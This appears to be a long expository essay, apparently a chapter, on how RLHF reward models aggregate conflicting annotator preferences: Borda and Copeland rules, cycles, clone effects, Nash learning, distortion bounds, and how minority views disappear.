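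Halpern and colleagues trace the win-rate equation to Ernst Zermelo, who derived it in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry found it independently in 1952, as did Ford in 1957. All of them, including Zermelo, assumed that the win probabilities came from a Bradley–Terry model. Anderson and three co-authors stated the link to Borda voting in roughly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) then brought it to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

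In the example, with C's score set to 0, the fitted scores are about 0.99 for A and 1.52 for B. The model predicts that A will beat B 37% of the time and C 73% of the time. Both figures should be 55%, but the fit still satisfies the equation because only their average has to be 55%.

### How a losing response picks the winner

If the developers drop C from the dataset, only the 55–45 split between A and B remains, so A gets the higher score, even though no annotator has changed their mind.

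C doesn't have to disappear for this to happen. Suppose the developers draw both responses in each comparison from the same mix, and let c be C's share of that mix. Counting a comparison between two copies of the same response as half a win, B's Borda score exceeds A's by

0.5c − 0.05

So B ranks first if C makes up more than a tenth of the sampled responses, and A ranks first if C makes up less. Collecting more labels would make the estimated win rates more precise but wouldn't change the mix of responses. Developers usually generate the responses with a language model, so the kinds of responses that model tends to produce affect whether the reward model scores bluntness or sympathy higher.

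Language models also tend to produce the same answer in many wordings. Suppose the dataset contains one version each of A and C and ten paraphrases of B that annotators find equally good. C is now only one in twelve responses, so B, which had ranked first, falls behind A. Most of B's comparisons are now ties between its paraphrases or narrow losses to A, and few are wins over C.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) defines a formal test for this weakness. A method passes if adding a response close enough to an existing one changes the existing scores by as little as we like, and if the two similar responses get nearly the same score. The paper proves that the standard Bradley–Terry fit, which penalizes large scores, fails the test.

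Procaccia and colleagues' remedy weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses it represents. If responses are points on a map, with similar texts close together, a response's weight is the share of the map that is closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. The loss for each comparison is multiplied by the weights of both responses. In one of their examples, the map is a square with responses at three corners, which get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy is added next to the third response, the two divide that part of the map, with weights of 0.025 and 0.395, and the first two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. They proved that this weighted fit passes their test if similar responses have similar value to every annotator.

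Procaccia and colleagues also tried both methods on descriptions of Paris. A small OpenAI model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average score at first, but art did after the researchers added near-duplicates. With the weighted fit, the averages hardly changed. They built this single case to demonstrate the problem, and they say it isn't evidence of how common near-duplicates are in practice. Their theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas a real response may appear in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses first.

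In the paracetamol example, the ten paraphrases of B would together get about the weight that B had alone. But the ranking of A and B would still depend on C, now through C's share of the map rather than its share of the sample. If C's territory covered less than a tenth of the map, A would come first. Halpern and colleagues note that, in general, the weights depend on how developers choose to measure similarity between texts. That choice is at least deliberate, unlike the number of paraphrases a language model happened to write.

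### What changes when developers take majority labels first

Many developers reduce the labels on each pair to a majority verdict before fitting. The proof still applies, but each P(y, z) is now 1 or 0, so a response's win rate is the share of its majority contests that it wins. Social choice theorists call ranking by this share Copeland's rule. In the example, A beats both B and C, and B beats C, so A ranks first. Using majority verdicts instead of the individual labels therefore reverses the order of A and B.

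Copeland's rule always puts a response first if it beats each of the others by majority, and adding paraphrases of B can't change that. But the rule ignores margins, so A's 55–45 win over B counts as much as B's unanimous win over C.

A majority vote among a few annotators is only a rough guide to what most annotators prefer. If annotators split 55–45 in favour of A over B and three random annotators label each comparison, A wins the vote about 57% of the time, only slightly more than the 55% for a single label. To come first in the fitted ranking, A has to win the vote more than two-thirds of the time, which requires at least 19 labels per comparison. HelpSteer2, one of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, has three to five annotators per pair. With so few, majority labelling would move the result only part of the way from Borda to Copeland, and B would still win.

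Only some other voting rules can be calculated from pairwise shares. Suppose one group has two annotators, who rank the responses B, A, C and C, A, B, and a second group has two who rank them A, B, C and C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly in both groups, so their pooled comparisons are identical, but a rule that counts first places would put A last in the first group and B last in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award points by position, only the Borda count can be calculated from pairwise shares. Copeland's rule, which doesn't award points by position, can also be calculated from them because it uses only the majority winner of each pair.

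### Labels that follow different criteria

Annotators may also disagree because they follow different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't in the reward model's input, including who the annotator is, which criterion they used and how carefully they read. The theorem holds whatever makes the labels conflict, so the model combines all of these by Borda score.

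Their experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged some comparisons by how helpful the responses were and others by how harmless. The two parts had very different prompts, so a model could have guessed the criterion from the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

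They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model, into several reward models. They tested these on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get a chatbot to break its safety rules. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which a reward model scored the harmful response higher.

| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
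|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, average score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, low score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten score levels, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten score levels, low score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful response in a quarter of the pairs. This fits the theory, since a harmful response that answers the question can win enough helpfulness comparisons to offset its losses on harmlessness. But almost any way of merging the two criteria would give a result between 3.7% and 52.4%, so the experiment isn't evidence for the Borda count in particular.

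The last four rows come from distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, each response has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the model is trained on the probability that a score drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version spreads each response's probability over ten evenly spaced scores. A large spread suggests that something missing from the input affects how people judge the response. It doesn't mean that the model needs more data, and it can remain however many labels developers collect.

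To measure hidden context in a whole dataset, the researchers calculated the share of variation in scores that came from differences between responses rather than from the spread of scores for each response. For the normal version, this share was 0.89 with helpfulness labels and 0.77 with harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 with both. The lower share revealed that the labels were mixed, even though the method had no information about which criterion applied to which comparison.

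The researchers also tried scoring each response by the first percentile of its distribution, so that a response does well only if even its low scores are good. A harmful answer that scores high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness then loses its advantage. Compared with the standard model, this cut the jailbreak rate from 25.1% to 20.3% in one version and 13.4% in the other, and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two percentage points. The smaller improvement amounts to nine fewer mistakes on 187 pairs. Scoring by the average gave a higher jailbreak rate than the standard model, so the benefit came from using the first percentile and not from learning a distribution alone.

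This was early work, on a 2023 model and with machine-made labels for half the data. Zhang and colleagues later studied disagreements among real annotators. They trained Bradley–Terry models on either majority verdicts or every individual label, then tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each of two datasets. On MultiPref pairs where annotators largely agreed, the models gave the annotators' preferred response an average win probability of 79% after training on majority verdicts and 67% after training on all labels. With either kind of training, the models favoured one response about as strongly on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. In the idealised theory, a model that sees every label could give evenly disputed responses similar scores, but keeping the dissenting labels isn't enough for a real network. Zhang and colleagues' own distributional models were better at telling disputed pairs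 from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A spread of scores still doesn't show who wants what. According to Halpern and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) finds, as Ge and colleagues did, that one comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish indifference from an even split between strong preferences.

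Other researchers have tried to recover the missing context. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the conflicting preferences of different groups as separate objectives. Variational preference learning uses a person's past choices to infer a short numerical code for their tastes, and gives that code to the reward model as an extra input. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the model can learn to ignore the code. On a simple dataset about pets, the codes separated two types of user, but on more varied prompts and responses the codes for all users formed one cluster. To test for this problem, they reversed every choice a user had made. The code changed sign in a working model but hardly changed in a failed one. When the code carries no information, the method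 goes back to learning a single reward for everyone, which pools their disagreements again.

### Broad appeal or blandness

Developers didn't choose the Borda count on purpose, but it has a respectable defence. Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring widely acceptable responses over those with intense but narrow support. In the example with A, B and C, 45% of annotators rank A last and nobody ranks B last, so a developer who has to give everyone the same answer might reasonably choose B.

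Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, the Borda score also matches the ranking by average utility when people's departures from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response. The same-distribution assumption rules out datasets in which some responses divide people much more than others, which is where the choice of voting rule matters most.

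Critics object that the Borda count rewards blandness. An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how much value this can lose. Response X has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Response Y has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and response Z has a value of 2 for everyone.

| | Average utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 60% |
| Y | 2.8 | 65% |
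| Z | 2 | 25% |

X has by far the highest average utility and beats each of the others by majority, but Y gets the highest Borda score because it beats Z so often. A response's Borda score depends only on how many alternatives each person ranks below it, so X's 7-point lead over Y counts the same as Y's 1-point lead over Z.

Ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences can hurt a minority as well as a majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, while the few who need the grants would benefit greatly from reading about them, so the reward model learns to leave the grants out. The researchers also warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences could let a small group with extreme views determine the model's behaviour.

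The defence is weaker for reward models than for elections, because "widely acceptable" here means acceptable compared with the other responses the developers sampled. Y ranks above X only because it beats Z. Without Z, X would win 60–40, even though Y would be just as acceptable as before.

### A forecast of labels is not yet a preference

The pooled data do support one kind of belief, a prediction of what annotators will choose. If 55% of annotators prefer A to B, then the best estimate of the probability that the next annotator from the same population will pick A is 55%, even if the labels reflect only taste.

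A reward model may not make this forecast well. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that the fitted scores reproduce the population's split if a Bradley–Terry model can represent it, but that it may not be able to when there are more than two responses. In the paracetamol example, the model gives A a 37% chance of beating B when the true figure is 55%. If we used its ranking to guess labels, we would be right on 67% of comparisons, compared with 70% if we used the ranking A, B, C.

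A more flexible model could learn each pair's probability separately and get all three right: 55%, 55% and 100%. Developers would still need a rule for choosing a response. Given these probabilities, the Borda count picks B and Copeland's rule picks A. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest separating the learning of preferences from the choice of response, so that developers can change the voting rule without relearning the preferences.

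Dai and Fleisig similarly distinguish generalising people's preferences to new responses from deciding how to combine those preferences, and say that RLHF research has focused almost entirely on the first. Developers can test generalisation by checking a reward model's accuracy on held-out labels. Training then uses the model as if the policy should give everyone the highest-scoring response, but high accuracy only shows that the model predicts what annotators will pick.

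## When do pooled preferences contradict themselves?

A reward model may predict some majorities wrongly even with unlimited data, and in a Condorcet cycle it always will. In the earlier example with three annotators, two-thirds prefer the blunt answer about paracetamol (A) to the sympathetic one (B), two-thirds prefer B to the thorough one (C), and two-thirds prefer C to A.

### Fitting scores to a cycle

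Under the Bradley–Terry model, a share of 2/3 corresponds to a score lead of ln 2, or about 0.69. To match all three majorities, the scores would have to satisfy

r(A) − r(B) = 0.69

r(B) − r(C) = 0.69

r(C) − r(A) = 0.69

The left sides add up to zero and the right sides to 2.08, so no scores can satisfy all the equations. Each response wins half of its comparisons, so the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50–50 split on every pair. The model would learn the same scores from annotators who had no preference and tossed a coin each time, even though here, for each response, two out of three people prefer a particular alternative.

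If the scores are exactly equal, training leaves the policy unchanged, however large β is. Real data are rarely that symmetrical. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B, and the other two majorities are still two-thirds. The fitted scores are then about 0.04 for A, 0 for C and −0.04 for B. If the starting policy gives each response a probability of one-third, training with β = 50 raises A's probability to 89%, although two-thirds of annotators still prefer C to A.

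Changing the formula that links scores to choices doesn't help when majority preferences form a cycle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that the response a majority prefers in each pair gets the higher score. They prove that, if no pair is tied, such scores exist exactly when there are no cycles.

We only need to check sets of three responses to tell whether there is a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. We can shorten any longer cycle in the same way.

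### How likely are cycles?

Liu and colleagues also prove that, with at least three annotators, cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. The chance of at least one cycle among n responses is at least

1 − c₁ × exp(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

Suppose three annotators rank the responses at random. The majority preferences among any three responses then have a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. If we divide 30 responses into ten separate sets of three, the chance that at least one set forms a cycle is 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or 44%. With 300 responses, it is 99.7%.

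The theorem also covers annotators who tend to agree. In this version, each annotator ranks the responses from the top down, choosing each next one from those remaining with probability proportional to its fixed weight. The annotators rank independently using the same weights, which stay within a fixed range no matter how many responses there are.

These assumptions limit what we can conclude about people from the result. If one response has weight 3 and another has weight 2, 60% of annotators will on average prefer the first, as in a Bradley–Terry model. If all the weights differ, a large enough group would therefore rank any fixed set of responses by weight, without cycles. The cycles in the theorem come from small panels judging many responses of similar quality. In the example above, a majority of three annotators will prefer the second response about 35% of the time. A developer with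 three annotators and hundreds of responses per prompt should therefore expect cycles even if everyone shares the same underlying taste, and could remove many of them by hiring more annotators. By contrast, the cycle among the blunt, sympathetic and thorough answers would remain even with a million people, if they split evenly between the three annotators' rankings.

There is little evidence about cycles of that kind. Liu and colleagues simulated populations by randomly choosing what share of people held each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the populations had a cycle. They cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence that cycles also occur in real preferences. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of language models' knowledge, but its "voters" were metrics such as accuracy, running time and length of output. It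 counted a subject as cyclic if any three metrics produced a cycle among any three models, so the figure is weak evidence of how common cycles are, even among metrics.

### One label per comparison

Reward learning works well in practice even though it can violate many axioms of voting theory. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, attribute this to the way developers collect data. Developers usually collect at most one label for each comparison, so the recorded share of labels favoring a response is either 0% or 100%. If one response wins its recorded comparison with each of the others, it has a 100% win rate and every other response has lost at least once, so the reward model ranks it first. When a pair has several labels, Xiao and colleagues recommend keeping only the majority verdict, which leads to Copeland's rule.

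This guarantee concerns the recorded labels, which may not match what most people prefer. In the previous section's example, 55% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. Suppose a different random annotator labels each of the three pairs:

| Recorded labels | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B and C | 30% | A ranks first |
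| B beats A and C | 45% | B ranks first |
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 25% | All scores are equal |

Whenever the recorded labels contain a winner, the reward model ranks it first, but the model ranks the majority's favourite first only 30% of the time. In a quarter of cases, the labels form a cycle that doesn't exist in the population's preferences.

The argument from win rates also assumes that the model can score each response separately, but a real network gives similar responses similar scores. If it is trained on 100 nearly identical pairs with one label each, and 55 of the labels favour the blunter response, the effect is much the same as a 55–45 split on a single pair. The reward model would then tend to rank by Borda score again.

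### Ranking a response below one that everyone likes less

Sharing parameters between responses can cause a worse failure. When scores are free, a reward model satisfies unanimity, because a response that everyone ranks above another also has the higher Borda score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that this guarantee disappears when scores must be a linear function of features:

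r(y) = θ₁ × feature 1 + … + θ_d × feature d

One way to build such a model is to remove the last layer of a language model, use the remaining layers' outputs as features, and learn only the weights θ.

A small example, simplified from their proof, shows how the failure happens. Suppose four responses differ in how detailed they are and how clearly they warn about risks. Seventy percent of the annotators score a response as detail plus 6 × warnings. The other 30% dislike detail and don't care about warnings.

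| Response | Detail | Warnings | Score for the 70% | Score for the 30% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 9 | −3 | 1.45 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 8 | −2 | 1.07 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.38 |
| S | 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.02 | −0.9 | 0.35 |

Everyone prefers S to R, the larger group because S has a slightly clearer warning and the smaller group because S is slightly less detailed. Suppose the dataset compares P with Q, P with R, Q with R, and S with R equally often, and annotators always choose the response they prefer. The best-fitting weights are then about 0.38 for detail and 0.31 for warnings, which give S a lower score than R.

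The model could rank S above R only if it weighted warnings more than five times as heavily as detail. But P and Q differ only in detail, and 70% of annotators choose P, so the model needs a substantial positive weight on detail. With five times that weight on warnings, its predicted chance that P and Q beat R would be far too high, since the true split is 70–30. The unanimous labels favor more weight on warnings relative to detail, but only weakly, because S and R have such similar features that changing the weights hardly changes the predicted chance that S wins.

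The fitted gap between R and S is only 0.03, but training with β = 50 would multiply the ratio of R's probability to S's by about five.

Ge and colleagues' own proof uses six responses, three of which are near-copies of the other three. It assumes that every annotator has compared every pair, so missing data doesn't cause the failure. The failure occurs for a broad class of convex loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss. With linear scores, using majority verdicts restores agreement with the majority ranking when a linear model can represent that ranking, but any rule that depends only on majority verdicts will sometimes violate unanimity.

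The researchers also give a rule that avoids the failure. It allows only rankings that a linear model can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these rankings, it selects for first place the response that wins the most majority contests, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. To apply the rule, a developer must know which preferences are unanimous, but with only a few labels per pair, they can only estimate this.

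Linear models are the easiest case to analyse, but Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) extended the result to richer kinds of reward model. As a remedy, the same work proposes reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss, which can enforce both unanimity and agreement with a consistent majority ranking. Halpern and colleagues don't expect perfect unanimity to be common in practice, but they consider the failure important because it means ignoring the strongest consensus a group can express, which no standard voting rule does.

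### Do richer features help?

More features would solve the problem with R and S, because a feature that only S had would let the model raise its score without changing the others. But no number of features can make scores fit a cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate the two problems. They compare a reward model's loss with the lowest loss that any predictor of the pooled choices could achieve, and split the difference exactly:

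excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss arises because responses with the same features must get the same score. The agreement cost is the remaining gap between the choice probabilities the features can distinguish and those the scores predict.

In the three-annotator cycle, suppose the features can't distinguish A from C. On average, the two have a 50% chance of beating B, so equal scores fit every comparison the model can distinguish. The agreement cost is zero, and the embedding loss is about 0.057 per comparison. If we add a feature that separates A from C, the embedding loss falls to zero, but the agreement cost rises to 0.057 because the model can now distinguish all three options and no scores fit the full cycle.

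Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the excess loss. The bound has two parts, one for distinctions the features lose and one for cycles in the preferences. As the features become richer, the part for lost distinctions can only shrink, while the guaranteed minimum for cycles can only grow. They conclude that the best amount of detail depends on the dataset and may lie in the middle. They also show that training the features and the scores together has no built-in tendency to find it.

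The decomposition doesn't by itself show that richer features make the total fit worse. In the cycle, the total stays at 0.057. If a model can apply any scoring function to its features, its scores need not depend on a new feature, so with unlimited data, adding one can't raise the lowest achievable loss. A higher total must come from something else, such as limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the scores.

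Dong and colleagues tested their theory on joke ratings, sushi rankings and human comparisons of chatbot dialogues. As the number of feature dimensions increased, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. The rising agreement cost shows that single scores don't fit these people's pooled choices perfectly, but it doesn't count cycles. In the 55–45 example, the Bradley–Terry model also fits badly, even though the majorities form the consistent ranking A, B, C.

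### Replacing the scores with a game

Developers could also replace the scores with a model that predicts, separately for each pair of responses, the share of people who prefer one to the other. Such a model can represent a cycle, but developers still need a rule for choosing a response.

One rule, called a maximal lottery, picks a response at random using carefully chosen probabilities. Germain Kreweras proposed it in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1980s. Imagine a game in which two players each pick a response. A player's payoff is the margin by which people prefer that player's response:

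M(y, z) = share who prefer y to z − share who prefer z to y

A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to responses so that its average margin against every response is at least zero. In game theory, this is an equilibrium strategy, so a player who uses it can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

In the cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a margin of 1/3. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three responses. The lottery's average margins are

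against A: (c − b)/3

against B: (a − c)/3

against C: (b − a)/3

None of these can be negative, so c must be at least b, a at least c, and b at least a. All three must therefore be equal, so the lottery gives each response a probability of 1/3.

Google DeepMind researchers applied this idea to language models in Nash learning from human feedback. The two players are policies, and each tries to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. The game has too many possible responses to solve directly, so developers approach the equilibrium by training the policy against versions of itself. They also penalise both players for moving away from the starting policy, as in ordinary RLHF.

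The policy sometimes gives only one response. Liu and colleagues prove that, when no pair is tied and there is no such penalty, this happens exactly when one response wins a majority against each of the others. A cycle among the other responses doesn't change this. In the 55–45 example, Nash learning always gives A, whereas reward learning on unlimited individual labels favours B.

Exact copies of a response don't affect how a maximal lottery treats the other responses, which is an advantage over the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can still affect it. If everyone slightly prefers a version with one typo corrected, the corrected version wins by a margin of 100%, the same as if the original had been dangerous.

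### How much average utility can each method lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare reward learning and Nash learning by the average utility that each could lose. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that an annotator picks y over z with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−η(u(y) − u(z))))

where η measures how sharply labels follow utilities. With η = 10, someone who values y by 0.1 more than z picks it 73% of the time, and someone who values it by 0.5 more picks it 99% of the time. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 would be perfect.

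With unlimited labels and no limit on how far the policy may move, the distortion is between about η and the order of η² for standard reward learning, and about η/2 for Nash learning. With η = 10, Nash learning is therefore guaranteed at least about a fifth of the best possible average utility, while reward learning is guaranteed only a twenty-fifth.

If each annotator labels only one pair, no method can guarantee an average utility within a factor smaller than about η/2 of the best possible, because the labels don't show how strongly people feel. Suppose 4.8% of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. With η = 10, every pair then splits 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.048, five times the 0.0095 of any other, but the labels don't show which response it is. If there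 are many responses, a guess will almost always miss it.

The proof that Nash learning achieves this limit is short. The logistic curve is steepest when two utilities are equal, where its slope is η/4, and it flattens as they move apart. From this, Gölz and colleagues derive a bound on how often y beats z across the population:

share who prefer y to z − ½ ≤ η × (L × average utility of y − ℓ × average utility of z)

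Here L is 1/4, and ℓ is close to 1/(2η) when η is large. The bound also holds when y and z are random draws from two policies. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against any policy, including the one with the highest average utility. If we put the Nash policy in place of y and the best policy in place of z, the left side is at least zero, so

best average utility ÷ Nash average utility ≤ L/ℓ ≈ η/2

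This argument doesn't work for reward learning, because the response that reward learning chooses is only guaranteed to do well against the mix of responses in the dataset. Gölz and colleagues therefore have to compare the chosen response with the mix, and then the mix with the best response. Each comparison can lose a factor of about η/2, which gives the upper bound of order η².

The gap can become much wider when the policy has to stay near its starting point. Suppose η = 10 and almost everyone values a response C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while one person in 5,000 values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. If C appears in the dataset tens of thousands of times as often as A or B, nearly all the comparisons involving A or B are against C. B wins these slightly more often than A does because of its few supporters, so B gets a higher score. If the starting policy almost never produces C, and the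 constraint prevents training from changing that, only A and B remain as options. The trained policy then produces B, whose average utility is 1/500 of A's.

In cases like this, the distortion of reward learning can grow exponentially with η, and if developers choose which responses to pair in a correlated way, the distortion can have no limit. Nash learning's distortion stays within its bound of about η/2, measured against any policy that moves no further from the starting policy. But the example depends on an extreme mismatch between the responses in the dataset and those the starting policy produces. The two roughly match if developers sample responses from the model they are about to train, and Gölz and colleagues don't know whether the exponential loss can occur when they match. Halpern and colleagues also cite a 2026 follow-up by Oko and others, subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian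 Aligner".

A method with a better worst case can still do worse on some datasets. Suppose the 55% who rank the responses A, B, C value them at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the 45% who rank them B, C, A value those at 1, 0.9 and 0. If labels follow utilities very closely, Nash learning picks A, with an average utility of 0.55, and reward learning picks B, with an average of 0.945. The ratios also depend on treating a utility of 0 as the same point for everyone. If we added 1 to all utilities, every method would get at least half of the best average, even though nobody's preferences would have changed.

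### What randomising doesn't settle

In the cycle, a policy that gives each response a third of the time treats the three annotators alike, but whichever response it gives, two of them would have preferred the same alternative. Two users who ask the same question may also get different answers, which may be acceptable if the answers differ in tone but not if they differ in the dose.

The probabilities in a maximal lottery can differ from the shares of people who rank each response first. Suppose 40% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, 20% rank them B, C, A, and 40% rank them C, A, B. The majorities still form a cycle, with margins of 0.6 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A. The maximal lottery gives A 20%, B 20% and C 60%, although A and C are each the favourite of 40%. Compared with the even three-way split, A does better against both B and C, but its probability falls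 from 33% to 20%. In a cycle of three, a response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A's probability depends on how decisively B beats C.

Liu and colleagues hope that Nash learning will preserve diverse preferences, because in their model one response rarely beats all the others. With three annotators, the chance that one does falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of responses. Like their theorem about cycles, this result is limited to small panels judging many similar responses. If 51% of a large population prefers one response to every alternative, an unpenalised Nash policy always gives that response.

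## How do minority views disappear?

Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users prefer the blunt answer about paracetamol (A) and 40% prefer the sympathetic one (B). Both answers give the right dose, so neither group is mistaken. A model trained on their comparisons may still give the blunt answer almost every time. The 40% can lose influence when developers recruit annotators, merge their labels, fit a reward model or train the policy.

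### Recruitment and majority labels

A group has no influence on the labels if no annotator belongs to it. Even random recruitment can miss a small group. If 5% of users share a view, a random panel of 40 annotators will include none of them 13% of the time. Developers often don't recruit at random. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) reports that feedback often comes from crowdworkers, tech workers and university students in rich Western countries. Coyne notes that developers also have to decide whether to remove annotators who give too many unexpected answers. Doing so removes careless workers, but also careful ones with unusual tastes.

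Suppose the annotators do split 60–40, like the users. If developers reduce the labels on each pair to a majority verdict, A wins 65% of the time with three annotators, 75% with eleven and 98% with 101. Condorcet's jury theorem uses the same arithmetic, but here 60% is the share of people who like blunt answers, not each juror's chance of being right, so adding annotators means the other 40%'s preference appears in fewer of the final labels.

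Majority labels can also hide what most people accept. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), participants could select more than one response, and across 321 sets of choices they usually did. The extra responses often had majority support too, so keeping only the winner discarded answers that most people had accepted. Some apparent disagreement may therefore come from forcing people to choose one response when they might have been happy with another.

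### One score for two groups

If developers keep every label, the fitted gap between A and B is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and the reward model correctly predicts the 60–40 split. But a prediction that is right for the population can be wrong for every group in it. Let η be a group's share of the annotators, p the group's chance of picking a given response, and q everyone else's. The pooled chance is ηp + (1 − η)q, so

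pooled chance − p = (1 − η)(q − p)

Suppose a 20% minority picks the shorter response 90% of the time and everyone else picks it 30% of the time. The pooled figure is 42%, which is 12 points too high for the majority and 48 points too low for the minority.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turn this into an impossibility result for reward models that are linear in a response's features. They prove that the parameters of a single reward model must differ from the ones that fit a particular group by at least

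ε(1 − η) / 4D

where D is a limit on the size of the features. With two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences. With more, it measures how much further this group is from a reference group than any other group is. From this they derive a minimum loss of reward for the group once developers train the policy. The minimum is larger for groups that are small or unusual, and it grows with the square of β. "Impossibility" is a strong word for the fact that one score can't fit two groups that want different things, but the result does show that the smaller group bears more of the error.

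Their experiments are early evidence that this happens in practice. In the first, they trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write about films. A simulated majority of 80% preferred positive text and the other 20% preferred short text. The trained model wrote very positive text that was longer than the minority wanted, even though a review can be both positive and short.

In the second experiment, GPT-4 played annotators with two sets of preferences, and the researchers varied how many annotators belonged to each group. They then measured how often a single reward model agreed with each group's choices:

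| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the minority's loss had occurred by 2:1, when the minority had lost 22 points and the majority had gained 6. At that ratio, the reward model predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than chance. The researchers also trained policies against these reward models and compared them with the starting model on 50 prompts. As the ratio went from 1:1 to 10:1, the policies' win rate by the minority's standards fell from 52% to 45%, while their win rate by the majority's standards stayed between 55% and 58%. But GPT-4 served as both the annotators and the judge, so the experiment shows how a minority can lose out but doesn't measure how much real minorities do.

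Under ideal conditions, a reward model ranks responses by Borda score, so the larger group's favourite doesn't always get the highest score at this stage. In the earlier example with three responses, the favourite of the 45% got the highest score. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) describes a single reward as a "majoritarian compromise", but this example doesn't fit that description.

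### How 60% becomes 99.97%

The largest loss can come in the last step. With an even starting policy, the best policy's odds of giving A are the odds in the labels raised to the power β:

odds of A = exp(β × ln 1.5) = 1.5^β

| Annotators who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 69% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

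The reward model's scores are the same in every column, so they still imply a 60–40 split when β is 20. But at that setting the trained model would give B about once in 3,300 answers.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* reports that developers typically use settings equivalent to a β between 10 and 100. In its example of a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the fitted scores reproduce those shares and the starting policy gives each answer equal probability, the optimal policy at a β of 10 gives the minimum wage a probability of 99.996%. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, which limits the effect.

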